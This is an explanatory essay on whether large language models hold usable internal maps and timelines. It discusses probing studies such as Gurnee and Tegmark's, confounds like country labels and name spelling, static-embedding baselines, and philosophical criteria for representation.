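# Do language models have usable maps and timelines? What decoding, error patterns and tests of use can show

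## What would count as a map inside a language model

A large language model is a program that learns to continue text by training on a very large body of it. The training text need not include any maps or calendars, only writing that sometimes mentions places and dates. Researchers can still recover roughly where a city lies from the numbers a model computes while it processes the city's name, and roughly when an event happened from those it computes for the event's name. They disagree about what this means. The model may contain something like a map or a timeline and use it to work out its answers, or the recovered positions may be a by-product of which words tend to occur together and play no part in the answers.

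Reno, Nevada, is far north of San Diego, California, and slightly west of it (119.8 degrees west against 117.2), even though Nevada as a whole is east of California. Suppose a researcher decodes both cities' coordinates from a model's internal numbers and gets them right to within half a degree. The researcher then asks the model which direction Reno is from San Diego, and it answers "northeast", a mistake many people make too. Does the model have a map of the western United States? The example is hypothetical, but researchers have run both kinds of test. *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (Gurnee and Tegmark, 2023) decoded the coordinates of tens of thousands of places, and *Distortions in Judged Spatial Relations in Large Language Models* (Fulman and colleagues, 2024) examined the spatial judgements of models such as GPT-4 Turbo.

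### How a researcher reads a position out of a model

A model first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, "statistical" might become "stat" and "istical". In training, the model receives a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every possible next token. An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal weights to make the token that actually came next more probable. Most chatbots go through a further stage in which human ratings of whole answers guide the adjustments.

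A language model processes tokens through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a list of numbers for each token, called the token's activation. In Llama-2, the family of open models that Gurnee and Tegmark mainly used, the list has between 4,096 and 8,192 numbers, depending on the size of the model. One can treat the list as the coordinates of a point in a space with that many dimensions, so at a given layer "Reno" is one point and "San Diego" is another.

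A linear probe is a weighted sum of those numbers. Gurnee and Tegmark ran the names of 39,585 places around the world through the models, saved the activation of each name's last token, and looked for weights that turned activations into latitudes and longitudes. They chose the weights W that minimise ‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖², where the rows of A are the activations and Y holds the true coordinates. The penalty λ‖W‖² keeps the weights small, which makes the probe less likely to memorise its examples. They then tested the probe on names they had held back. A property is decodable when a probe can predict it for held-out items.

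The usual score is R-squared, or R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)², where y is a true value, ŷ the probe's output and ȳ the average of the true values. Perfect predictions score 1, and a probe that outputs the average every time scores 0. Here is an example with made-up outputs for four cities:

| City | True longitude (°W) | Probe's output (°W) | Squared error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| San Diego | 117.2 | 119.0 | 3.24 |
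| Reno | 119.8 | 118.0 | 3.24 |
| Miami | 80.2 | 79.0 | 1.44 |
| Boston | 71.1 | 72.0 | 0.81 |

The squared errors add up to about 8.7, and the squared distances of the true longitudes from their average add up to about 1,881. R² is therefore 1 − 8.7/1,881, or 0.995, even though this probe wrongly puts Reno east of San Diego. When the places are spread over a continent, R² depends mostly on getting the right coast, so a probe can score nearly perfectly and still make this mistake.

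Any such score also needs a baseline, and static word embeddings are a natural one. They assign each word one fixed vector, learned from which words occur near it, so "Reno" has the same vector in every sentence. These vectors have considerable structure. For example, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is close to the one for "queen". *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) uses static embeddings as a baseline for decoding results. If a probe can also decode longitude from them, then word statistics are enough to recover it, without any processing by a language model's layers.

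### Decodable, used, and useful for more than one thing

Saying that a model "represents" geography can mean that positions can be decoded from it, that its answers depend on those positions, or that the positions belong to a structure it uses to answer many different questions, including new ones. People often treat these claims as one, but each needs its own evidence.

A map counts as decodable only if a probe works on held-out items and simpler explanations can't account for its success. Gurnee and Tegmark describe one such explanation. Suppose a model's activations record only which country a place belongs to. A probe can then multiply each country's marker by the coordinates of that country's centre and add up the results. It will put every place at the centre of its country and score well, although the coordinates come from the probe and not from the model's activations. A probe could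 do the same with American states. The centre of Nevada lies near 116.6 degrees west and the centre of California near 119.5, so a probe using only state membership would wrongly put Reno east of San Diego.

A probe cannot settle whether answers depend on a decoded position, because that is a causal question, as Gurnee and Tegmark also point out. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) describe a simple case in which a probe could decode coordinates that have no effect on the output. The activation has two parts, and the later layers read only the part that doesn't contain the coordinates. Testing whether the output depends on the coordinates requires an intervention, which means changing the activation directly and observing whether the output changes as predicted. Li and colleagues cite a network that Radford and colleagues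 trained in 2017 to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. One unit tracked whether a review was favourable. The network wrote negative text when the researchers fixed that unit at zero and positive text when they fixed it at one. The equivalent test for Reno would be to push the city's activation along the probe's east-west direction and see whether answers about Reno shift accordingly.

A structure could pass that test and still help answer only one kind of question. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, Melanie Mitchell describes a scale, proposed by Jacob Andreas of MIT, that ranks models by the questions they can help answer. A look-up table stores answers to a fixed set of questions. A map can be used to answer any static question about the things on it. An orrery, a clockwork model of the solar system, adds motion, and a simulator adds causes, so one can ask what would happen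 if the Sun were heavier. A look-up table with an entry for San Diego and Reno doesn't help with Reno and Fresno, whereas a map gives directions, distances and neighbours even for pairs nobody has asked about.

Success on familiar questions is weak evidence for a map. Li and colleagues observe that a program could predict every next board in tic-tac-toe from a table of move sequences, and that it would be odd to say the program has a model of the game. A test for a map therefore has to vary the questions, preferably in ways the training did not cover. Quanta Magazine's *‘World Models,’ an Old Idea in AI, Mount a Comeback* describes a language model that gave nearly perfect directions between points in Manhattan until researchers blocked 1% of the streets at random. Its performance then collapsed, though a model using a consistent street map could have found a way around.

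A usable world model is a structure that mirrors relations in the world and passes all of these tests. If information predicts a property but the model does not use it as a representation of that property, it is only a decodable correlate.

### What people have meant by a world model

The modern idea goes back to the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik, whose *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) suggested that people and animals have in their heads a "small-scale model" of their surroundings and their possible actions, and can try out alternatives on it before they act. By a model, Craik meant a physical system with a similar "relation-structure" to the process it imitates. Kelvin's tide predictor, a machine of pulleys and levers, looks nothing like the sea, but it combines oscillations of various frequencies to produce a result that closely follows the rise and fall of the water at a given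 place. By this standard, we should look inside a language model for a set of relations that behave as the geographical ones do, rather than for a picture of Nevada.

The American psychologist Edward Tolman introduced the term "cognitive map" in 1948. In an experiment he and his colleagues had published in 1946, rats learned a roundabout route to food. The experimenters then blocked that route and opened a fan of new paths, and more rats chose the path that led towards the food than any other. A rat that had learned only a chain of turns would have had no reason to prefer that path. *A historical examination of the evidence for cognitive maps*, a review of studies with this "sunburst" maze, describes the later evidence as far from simple and notes that some scholars want to give up the concept. Delmore (2025), in *Re-Charting Tolman's Cognitive Maps*, argues that reading the 1948 article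 through later psychology badly distorts it. The test is still a good one regardless of how rats perform, because a map should support a shortcut that a memorised route does not.

The term "world model" is now used more loosely. *Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2026) describes world models as internal representations that simulate aspects of the world, track entities and capture causes, in contrast to representations based solely on statistical correlations. In robotics and video generation, the term usually refers to a system that predicts what will happen next from current observations, and *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) finds this framing across the field. A map of cities is simpler, since cities don't move.

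Li and colleagues' definition of a world model fits a map, because it requires only that a network represent the state of the world. Let w be that state, α the process by which people write text about it, and f₁ the model's earlier layers. A probe g reads coordinates off the activations those layers produce. The activations contain a world model if g(f₁(α(w))) = φ₁(w), where φ₁ looks up the true coordinates and both g and φ₁ are simple functions. Li and colleagues call the world model "learned" only if no equally simple function can read the coordinates directly from the input. They think Gurnee and Tegmark's result needs more work to meet that condition, because word co-occurrence already carries rough geographic information.

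Li and colleagues' causal condition is h(f₂(z)) = φ₂(g(z)), where z is the activations, f₂(z) is the model's answer, and g(z) is the decoded coordinates. The function h extracts the compass direction from the answer, and φ₂ works out a direction from the coordinates. For Reno and San Diego, the decoded coordinates give north-northwest and the model's answer gives northeast, so the equation fails for this pair, though it could still hold for most others. Li and colleagues expect such equations to hold only approximately in real networks, and they allow that a network may combine a world model with rules of thumb.

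### When a correspondence does some work

Philosophers have approached the same problem through structural correspondence. For example, a model's activations preserve the east-west order of cities if some relation holds between the activations of two cities whenever one lies west of the other. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, cautions that such correspondences are easy to find, since with enough freedom in pairing things up one can match almost any structure to almost any other. On the account Williams examines, a structure represents something only if the system uses the correspondence and this use explains its success at some task.

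Williams divides exploitation into causal sensitivity and success relevance. Causal sensitivity means that later processing responds to the internal relation. Neurons might differ slightly in hue, and those differences might happen to correspond to something outside the head, but presumably nothing in the brain responds to hue. Success relevance means that the system does better because the relation matches a particular part of the world. Distances in a frog's neural activity could by chance match the distances among some asteroids, but that match would not help the frog catch flies.

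For language models, the main rival explanation is that the activations reflect the structure of text. People write about neighbouring places together, so patterns of word use resemble the map. A model might exploit a match with those patterns, and its match with the Earth would then be a side effect. Williams suggests adjusting the activations to fit the real-world structure more closely, separately adjusting them to fit the word statistics more closely, and comparing the effects on performance. This requires cases where the two structures differ. They probably differ for Australia, because the word "Australia" may well appear more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", the capital.

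The experiment also requires deciding what counts as good performance. If Poland moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone had heard, "Warsaw" would still be the best next-token prediction, but it would be a false answer. Williams argues that a model trained only to predict the next token succeeds when it produces probable text, while training on human ratings can make truth part of the task.

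Gładziejewski and Miłkowski (2017), in *Structural representations*, treat exploiting a map as ordinary causation. If an experimenter could distort a rat's internal map of a maze, the rat's success at finding food should fall in proportion to the distortion. They also distinguish maps from detectors, such as the metal strip in a thermostat. The strip bends further with each degree, so its shapes follow the order of the temperatures. The thermostat would work just as well if that order were scrambled, as long as each shape still switched the furnace correctly, whereas a map with its places scrambled is useless. A language model might handle city names as the thermostat handles temperatures. If Reno's activation only ever triggers the output "Nevada", the model doesn't use its position relative to San Diego's, even if a probe can read that position accurately.

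### Why a map must be able to be wrong

The philosopher Fred Dretske defined "carrying information" so that a state carries the information that something is true only if it is true. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that this rules out misrepresentation. But maps can be wrong, and their errors explain why people get lost.

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) sets three criteria for saying that a model represents a property: its activations bear information about the property, the model uses that information for its task, and the activations can in principle misrepresent the property. Harding imagines BERT, an early language model, wrongly classing "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher might suggest that the model treats "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation can be tested, because if it is right, correcting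 the model's internal state should also correct its judgement.

The misrepresentation criterion is disputed. *Representation in large language models* (2025) omits it on the grounds that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves, and *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) treats it as redundant given its other requirements. Miłkowski, in *Representationalism and Rationality*, thinks misrepresentation is indispensable for learning from mistakes and for explaining certain failures of action. Experimenters can mostly set this dispute aside, because if answers depend on internal positions, errors in the positions should carry through to the answers whether or not the definition includes misrepresentation.

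Errors in a map should also carry through to the model's answers in a recognisable pattern. If a model computes directions from a map on which Reno sits three degrees too far east, it should get the direction wrong from Los Angeles as well as from San Diego, and it should underestimate the distance from Reno to Salt Lake City. In the invented case, however, the decoded position is right and the answer is wrong. The later layers may use the relation between the two states rather than the cities' coordinates. They may use the coordinates but convert them incorrectly into a compass direction. Or the probe may read something that the later layers do not use. One wrong answer is not enough to distinguish between these explanations, but answers to a range of other questions about Reno might be.

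A map can contain errors and still be useful. Gładziejewski and Miłkowski note that good maps are simplified, selective and even distorted, and that beyond some point the benefit of extra fidelity no longer justifies the effort. The London Underground diagram misstates distances and bearings all over the city, yet passengers find their way with it every day. Craik thought that any working model must break down somewhere because it differs from what it imitates. Accuracy and usability should therefore be measured separately. A language model could place all of Nevada too far east and reason consistently from that placement, in which case it has a usable map with a mistake in it. Another could yield coordinates with an R² of 0.99 but not use them, instead producing every direction it gives from stock phrases about which state lies east of which.

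## How places and dates are read from activations

Researchers have measured the accuracy of decoded positions far more often than they have tested whether models use them. The present debate started with Gurnee and Tegmark's probing results, but *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (2021) had already probed earlier models for the coordinates of cities and described the amount of geographic information in those models as "limited". Gurnee and Tegmark suspect that model size explains the difference in results. The largest model in the 2021 paper had 345 million weights, while their largest, Llama-2-70B, has 70 billion.

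### Six datasets and one regression

Gurnee and Tegmark compiled three lists of places and three lists of things with dates. For the world list they took cities, lakes, buildings and other places from DBpedia, a database extracted from Wikipedia. They dropped places whose articles had fewer than 5,000 views over three years, since a model may never have learned where an obscure place is. The dates are years of death for historical figures (from 1000 BC to AD 2000), release dates for songs, films and books, and publication dates for New York Times headlines. These are the R² scores on test names for Llama-2-70B, at a layer 60% of the way through the model:

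| Dataset | Names | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| World places | 39,585 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures | 37,539 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
| Headlines | 28,389 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

In the basic version of the experiment, the model receives only a name, and the probe is applied to the name's last token. A token's activation can draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones, so the last token is the only one at which the model has processed the whole name. However, about a quarter of the world places ended with a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa", and a probe on the last token would have read the word "Iowa". Gurnee and Tegmark therefore rewrote such names in the form "Iowa's Dallas County". The name still includes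 the state, but the probe no longer reads directly from it.

Gurnee and Tegmark's probes use ridge regression, whose best weights have an exact formula: W = (AᵀA + λI)⁻¹AᵀY. A, Y and λ are as before, and I is the identity matrix. When λ is zero, this is ordinary least squares. To choose λ, they left out one training name at a time, predicted its place or date from the rest, and kept the value of λ that gave the smallest errors.

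A latitude and longitude probe on Llama-2-70B has 16,384 weights, enough to memorise a good deal, so it matters how names are split between the training and test sets. A random split would have put some of an artist's songs in each set, and the probe could then have dated a test song from its artist alone. Gurnee and Tegmark therefore kept all of an artist's or author's works in the same set. They did the same for New York buildings that belong to one complex, such as a university.

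The scores rose smoothly over the first half of the layers and then levelled off. They also rose with model size. For world places, R² was 0.881 in the Llama-2 model with 7 billion weights, 0.896 in the one with 13 billion and 0.911 in the largest. Pythia, another family of open models, did much worse, probably because its training text was about a seventh as long. *Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (De Sabbata, Mizzaro and Roitero, 2025) describes later work by Godey and colleagues on smaller models, in which accuracy also rose with the amount of geographic information in the training data.

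The nonlinear probe passes the activation through 256 intermediate units before it produces an answer, so it can fit curved relationships. It hardly improved on the linear probe. The largest gain for any Llama-2 model and dataset was 0.02, and it did worse on several datasets. Gurnee and Tegmark conclude that space and time are represented linearly, or are at least linearly decodable. This doesn't hold for every model. Nonlinear probes were clearly more accurate in *Can LLMs Learn to Map the World from Local Descriptions?* (2025), which includes a model trained on shortest-path routes. The linear probe's average distance error rose from 3.01 to 18.68 in that model, and a linear probe for the distance between two places reached an R² of only 0.20.

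When Gurnee and Tegmark put "What is the latitude and longitude of" before a place name, the probe did about as well as it did on the bare name. This suggests that the model computes something about location whether or not the prompt requires it. But putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the probe's scores more than the researchers had expected.

### How country labels can pass for a map

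The most serious objection to this result is Gurnee and Tegmark's own, that the probe may be assembling the map from country labels. Suppose that a model's activation for a town consists of three switches, one each for France, Poland and Japan. All French towns get (1, 0, 0), all Polish towns (0, 1, 0) and all Japanese towns (0, 0, 1). Nothing in these activations puts France closer to Poland than to Japan, since all three points are equally far apart. A probe trained on many towns will still learn a useful weight for each switch, namely the average longitude of that country's towns. Say these averages are 2, 19 and 138 degrees east. Here is how the probe does on six test towns, with rounded longitudes:

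| Town | Activation | True longitude (°E) | Probe's output (°E) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Brest | (1, 0, 0) | −4 | 2 |
| Strasbourg | (1, 0, 0) | 8 | 2 |
| Szczecin | (0, 1, 0) | 15 | 19 |
| Lublin | (0, 1, 0) | 23 | 19 |
| Fukuoka | (0, 0, 1) | 130 | 138 |
| Sapporo | (0, 0, 1) | 141 | 138 |

R² comes to 0.99, even though the whole map came from the coordinates in the probe's training data.

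If we now train the probe only on French and Polish towns, the Japan switch is off for every town in the training set. A weight on that switch can't reduce the training error, so the ridge penalty keeps the weight at zero. If the probe has a constant term, it will put both Fukuoka and Sapporo at 10.5 degrees east, halfway between the French and Polish averages and roughly the longitude of Hamburg. The probe would do much better on a model whose activations contained a number that grew steadily from west to east, because the weight learned in Europe would still apply in Japan.

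Gurnee and Tegmark ran this test on the real data, leaving out one country, US state, New York borough, century, decade or year at a time. They scored the predictions by proximity error. If the probe puts Lisbon in the Atlantic, Lisbon's proximity error is the share of all places whose predicted positions are closer to the real Lisbon than that point is. Chance is 0.5. They prefer this measure to kilometres because an error of 500 km matters far more on the US East Coast than in Siberia.

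For world places in Llama-2-70B, the average error was 0.071 when the probe's training data included other places in the same country and 0.164 when it did not. The second result is much worse but still far better than chance. Gurnee and Tegmark's plots show the held-out countries in roughly the right positions relative to the others, but not at the right coordinates. The researchers take this as weak evidence that the model has spatial features of its own, and that the probe memorises how to convert them into latitude and longitude.

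I would emphasize "weak", as they do, because broader labels could produce the same result. If the example had a fourth switch that was on for all of East Asia, and the training set included some Korean and Chinese towns, the probe would learn a large weight for that switch and place Japan in about the right part of the world. The measure also gives little weight to order inside a country. A probe that put every Japanese town in Seoul would have a low proximity error, although it could not tell Sapporo from Fukuoka.

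Leaving out whole groups raised the error much less for dates than for places. Leaving out a century raised it only from 0.115 to 0.119 for historical figures, and leaving out a decade raised it from 0.105 to 0.122 for songs, films and books. Century labels alone would have failed this test, as the country switches did. But broader labels such as "medieval" could again help the probe, and most missing centuries have neighbours on both sides to guide it. At the other extreme, leaving out a New York borough raised the error from 0.262 to 0.433, close to the error from guessing.

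Gurnee and Tegmark conjecture that the model may have a mesh of reference points at several scales and represent a place as a combination of the nearest points at each scale. Such a scheme would fall between labels and coordinates. If they are right, the dispute is partly about how finely the model divides space, because labels for ever smaller and overlapping regions eventually amount to coordinates.

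An ordinary probe predicts a fixed target, such as longitude. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (Modell, 2026) instead searches for the smooth functions of location that a linear probe can predict best from Llama-2-7B's activations. Among 17,381 US places, the best such function was more predictable than either latitude or longitude. Modell then recombined the top 32 functions to concentrate each in as small an area as possible, and many of the results covered a single state. The recombination favours small areas by design, but it does not use state borders. For release dates, the most predictable function was nearly the year itself, while the recombined ones picked out decades. The same activations therefore seem to contain both something like labels and something like a scale.

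### What the probe and the names contribute

A probe might also learn its task from the training examples, largely regardless of what the activations contain. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with probes that predicted parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might always count as an adverb. A probe can succeed at this only by memorising words. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, whereas a nonlinear one scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The difference, which they call selectivity, was 26.0 points for the linear probe and 4.5 for the nonlinear one, so the nonlinear probe's high score is much weaker evidence about ELMo. This is one reason it matters that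 Gurnee and Tegmark's result doesn't depend on nonlinear probes.

Place names need a different control because each name usually occurs only once in a dataset. If Reno is in the test set with random coordinates, the probe can't have memorised them during training. *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* instead shuffles the coordinates in ten different ways and reports 1 − E/E₀, where E is the probe's error on the true coordinates and E₀ is its average error on the shuffled ones. A probe scores 0 if these errors are equal and 1 if it predicts the true coordinates perfectly.

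But shuffling locations town by town cannot detect a probe that reads only country labels. The shuffle scatters each country's towns over the globe, so a probe that reads only the three switches would do badly on the control task and well on the real one, and would therefore look highly selective. Detecting it requires moving countries as blocks, for example by swapping Poland and Japan with all their towns, because the probe would learn that scrambled map as easily as the true one. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation "genuinely encodes" the property, but for places, country labels alone can produce high selectivity.

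Some of the score comes from the spelling of the names. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, predicted Gurnee and Tegmark's coordinates and dates from only the two- to four-character sequences in each name, without a language model. R² was 0.61 for world places, 0.46 for US places and 0.60 for historical figures, but only 0.16 for songs, films and books. Spelling helps predict location because endings such as "-ville" and "-grad" are more common in some regions than others. For world places, the probe on Llama-2-70B's activations reached 0.91, so by Garg's measure it explains (0.91 − 0.61)/(1 − 0.61), or 77%, of the variance that spelling leaves unexplained.

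For New York, by contrast, spelling alone gives 0.33, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.29 to 0.37. The largest Llama-2's 0.36 is inside that interval, and the smallest model's 0.22 is below it. Gurnee and Tegmark had seen the larger model's improvement as a hint that sufficiently large models could form detailed maps of individual cities. Garg points out that the larger model may just make better use of borough names and numbers in the strings. Given this and the near-failure on held-out boroughs, there is little reason to think Llama-2 has a map of New York.

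Another baseline is an untrained network. *World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) reports an R² of 0.988 for the coordinates of Manhattan intersections read from a trained model, and 0.534 for a randomly initialised model of the same design. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, explain that an untrained network computes random nonlinear functions of its input, and that with enough of them, almost any smooth property of the input becomes linearly readable. In their simulation with points in a square, an untrained network about 100 units wide already gave an R² close to 1.

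Kutluozen and colleagues suggest also predicting the activations from the coordinates. In a wider version of the simulation, the coordinates explained 99% of the variation in one trained network's features but only about 20% in the random one's. Their argument is a bigger concern for the vision models they studied than for place names, because a picture contains an object's position, which a random network can preserve, but the word "Reno" doesn't contain a longitude.

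Gurnee and Tegmark reduced the activations to their principal components, the directions along which activations vary most, and trained probes on the top few. The probes needed far fewer components to put places and dates in the right order than to predict their values accurately. The researchers infer that space and time account for a noticeable share of the variation, and that the probe needs its many other weights mainly to convert the model's scale into degrees and years.

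### A globe from the same place names

Latitude and longitude are awkward targets for a probe because longitude jumps from 180 degrees east to 180 degrees west in the Pacific, which puts neighbours such as Fiji and Samoa at opposite ends of the scale. In *There is a globe in your LLM*, jacob_drori (2024) avoided this problem by training a probe to predict three-dimensional positions. For latitude φ and longitude θ, on a globe of radius 1, these are x = cos φ cos θ, y = cos φ sin θ and z = sin φ. On held-out places from Gurnee and Tegmark's list, with activations from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the average error was 535 miles in a straight line through the Earth, or about the distance from Paris to Berlin.

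Linear probes can read places' positions both as latitude and longitude and as x, y and z coordinates on a globe. Country labels would explain both results at least as well as the model having two kinds of map. If an activation contained only latitude and longitude, a linear probe could not recover exact x, y and z coordinates from it, because x, y and z are nonlinear functions of latitude and longitude. With country labels, the probe can give each country a centre in any coordinates the researcher chooses. The choice of places also favours this explanation, because jacob_drori removed about 7,000 of the 40,000 places and kept only those whose country the model could name.

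One commenter on the post suspected that simple associations between nearby place names would give a similar result. *World Properties without World Models* has since tested that idea by repeating the decoding with static embeddings. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) derives such geometry mathematically from word co-occurrence.

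### Other readouts and newer models

Probes may learn geography from the coordinates they are trained on. De Sabbata and colleagues avoided training on coordinates and instead measured whether places near each other have similar activations. They used Moran's I, a standard statistic in geography that is positive when neighbours have similar values. With about 20,000 place names from the UK, Italy and four US states around New York, they found enough clustering in Mistral-7B to reject the hypothesis that it stores places without regard to location. But each prompt also named the place's country, province or state, as in "Verona, New Jersey", and they averaged the activations over the whole prompt. Neighbouring places therefore often shared words, and the researchers expected some similarity for that reason alone.

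Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, recovered meaningful chronological and geographic order using only a few examples. They worked with commercial embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector and don't give access to their internal activations. To get a time axis, they subtracted the vector of an early text from that of a late one, added up several such differences, and ranked all other texts by how closely their vectors pointed along the result. The method is attractive because a handful of examples leaves little room for memorising a table of countries. However, the content of a speech tends to reveal its date, so success with State of the Union addresses is weaker evidence than success with bare names.

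Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*, trained gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B to describe locations in Los Angeles and London, using text from Airbnb listings, and withheld whole regions of each city. Models that received coordinates as ordinary text were best at recalling descriptions they had seen. Models that received each location as a continuous vector did better in the withheld regions, and probes and clustering suggested that their activations were more spatially organised. Good recall of known places is therefore a poor guide to how a model organises space internally, and most probing datasets consist of well-known places.

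A direction is a relation between two places, so decoding one place at a time does not fully address the Reno question. Radouane, Moreno and Tamine (2026), in *Geo-Spatial Concept Probing of Large Language Models*, trained linear classifiers to read relations such as "west of", "close to" and "borders" from models' activations for questions about pairs of UK wards, or small electoral districts. When trained on one part of the country and tested on another, the classifiers worked fairly well for the Llama and Qwen models but poorly for the Mistral ones. The models answered multiple-choice questions with moderate accuracy, but their answers were often inconsistent when Radouane and colleagues paired yes-or-no questions with their opposites. For example, a model might correctly agree that one ward is east of another and then also agree that it is west of it.

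## How much of the map is already in word statistics

Psychologists recovered rough maps from text long before anyone probed a large language model. In *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, Louwerse and Zwaan (2009) used 50 large American cities to test whether places close to each other tend to be mentioned together in writing. "Memphis", for example, should occur near "Nashville" more often than near "Chicago". Two cities may never share a paragraph in a modest amount of text, so the researchers used latent semantic analysis, which compares the contexts in which words occur. It starts from a table of which words occur in which paragraphs, compresses each word's row to 300 numbers, and scores two words as similar if the resulting vectors point in similar directions. The researchers then used multidimensional scaling to place the cities on a plane, with similar cities close together.

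This procedure used no true coordinates, so it could not have learned a map from its training targets, as a probe can. One axis of the layout still correlated with longitude (0.61 for text from the Wall Street Journal, about 0.3 for the New York Times and the Los Angeles Times), and the other correlated with latitude (0.32 to 0.44). These maps are poor compared with those of 28 students in Memphis, who marked the same cities on a blank sheet. The students' average positions correlated with the true ones at about 0.8 on both axes. Louwerse and Zwaan found correlations similar to the lower newspaper figures, 0.36 and 0.32, when they counted how often two city names occurred within five words of each other in a trillion words of web text. This suggests that the newspaper result was not due only to shared state names, which are common because newspaper stories tend to open with a city and its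 state.

Such a layout doesn't distinguish north from south or east from west. Gatti, Marelli and colleagues (2022), in *Spatial Representations Without Spatial Computations*, added these directions by comparing each city with the words for the cardinal points. They defined a city's linguistic latitude as cos(city, North) − cos(city, South), where cos is the cosine of the angle between two static vectors, and defined linguistic longitude in the same way from East and West. Across 25 European capitals and eight languages, true latitude accounted for 24% of the variation in linguistic latitude, and true longitude for 10% of the variation in linguistic longitude. They also asked Italian students which of two Italian cities lies further north. The true difference in latitude better predicted whether the students were right, but the difference in linguistic latitude better predicted how fast they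 answered.

Feuerstein and colleagues later applied the same arithmetic, apart from scaling, to commercial embedding models. The calculation already recovers some geography from static vectors, but they present their orderings as further evidence that language models form representations grounded in the real world.

*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* compared language models with static vectors, using 3,527 cities. It scored probes on a scale from 0 (no better than on shuffled coordinates) to 1. A linear probe scored 0.50 on Word2Vec's static vectors, 0.36 on GPT-2, and 0.45 and 0.56 on two sizes of BERT. With a nonlinear probe, Word2Vec scored highest, at 0.67. Average errors ranged from about 2,500 to 5,000 km, so the probes could usually place a city on the right continent but not much more precisely. The researchers concluded that the language models were not significantly better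 than Word2Vec. They suggested that many small patterns in how people write about places add up to a rough map. For example, people often write about "the bridge between Copenhagen and Malmö", which puts the two names close together even though the cities are in different countries.

### The same places without a language model

Those models were small, and Gurnee and Tegmark reported much higher scores for Llama-2 without a static baseline on the same places. *World Properties without World Models* provides that baseline. Barenholtz kept their list of places, their split into training and test names, and their ridge regression, but replaced each activation with the average of the static vectors for the words in the name. For "Dallas County", this is the average of the vectors for "Dallas" and "County". With three widely used sets of static vectors, R² for coordinates was 0.50 (GloVe), 0.56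 (Word2Vec) and 0.59 (fastText), compared with the published 0.88 for Llama-2-7B.

An R² of 0.5 to 0.6 is no better than what Garg obtained from the spelling of the names alone, so averaged word vectors are a low bar. One reason is that they cannot distinguish places that share a name. Perth in Scotland and Perth in Australia get the same vector. Barenholtz therefore added a stronger baseline, Wikipedia2Vec, which has a separate vector for each Wikipedia article. Training fits an article's vector to the words around links to that article and to the articles it is linked with. The vector is still static. These are the results for the 5,984 test places that have such a vector:

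| Input to the probe | R² (latitude, longitude) | Median error | Within-country correlation (latitude, longitude) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GloVe, averaged over the name | 0.48, 0.55 | 3,480 km | 0.07, 0.05 |
| Wikipedia2Vec words, averaged over the name | 0.61, 0.66 | 2,879 km | 0.13, 0.09 |
| Wikipedia2Vec, one vector per article | 0.79, 0.79 | 2,448 km | 0.25, 0.11 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77, 0.81 | 1,192 km | 0.21, 0.13 |
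| Llama-2-7B | 0.89, 0.90 | 758 km | 0.36, 0.24 |

By R², the article vectors match Pythia-2.8B and come within about 0.1 of Llama-2-7B. For historical figures' year of death, they reach 0.80, which is statistically indistinguishable from Llama-2-7B's 0.82. So a good part of what looked like the work of a language model may be identifying which Perth, for example, a name refers to. Fixed associations may then account for most of the remaining performance.

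The article-vector baseline compares less well with the language models on median error than on R². Its median error of 2,448 km is roughly the distance from London to Moscow, while Llama-2-7B's 758 km is about the distance from London to Zurich. Even Pythia, which has the same R² as the article vectors, has half their median error. R² depends on squared errors, so putting a few places on the wrong continent can offset many good predictions. Pythia apparently makes more of these large errors but is otherwise much more precise.

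The comparison is uneven, as Barenholtz acknowledges. Each article vector is already matched to the right place, whereas a language model has to identify the place from its name. The article vectors also come from Wikipedia, as does the list of places. On the other hand, the language models' activations have thousands of numbers and the static vectors only 300. This difference matters little, because cutting Llama-2-7B's activations to 300 components lowers R² by only 0.01 or 0.02. Llama-2's advantage comes from its layers rather than from better word vectors at its input. When Barenholtz averaged the model's input vectors over all tokens of a name, before any layer had processed them, R² was only 0.53 for latitude and 0.60 for longitude.

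To find out what information a probe on static vectors might be using, Barenholtz checked whether the similarity of about 16,000 common words to a place's name varied with the place's position. Names of eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "centred", and names of western places were closer to "ucla" and "purdue", which are American universities. The strongest of these correlations was 0.45. A weighted sum of many such similarities gives a rough coordinate, even though none of the words is itself a coordinate.

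### What the extra accuracy consists of

A predictor that gives every place the average coordinates of its true country scores an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude, which is higher than Llama-2-7B's. Nearly all the variation in coordinates is therefore between countries, so R² mostly measures whether a probe gets the country right.

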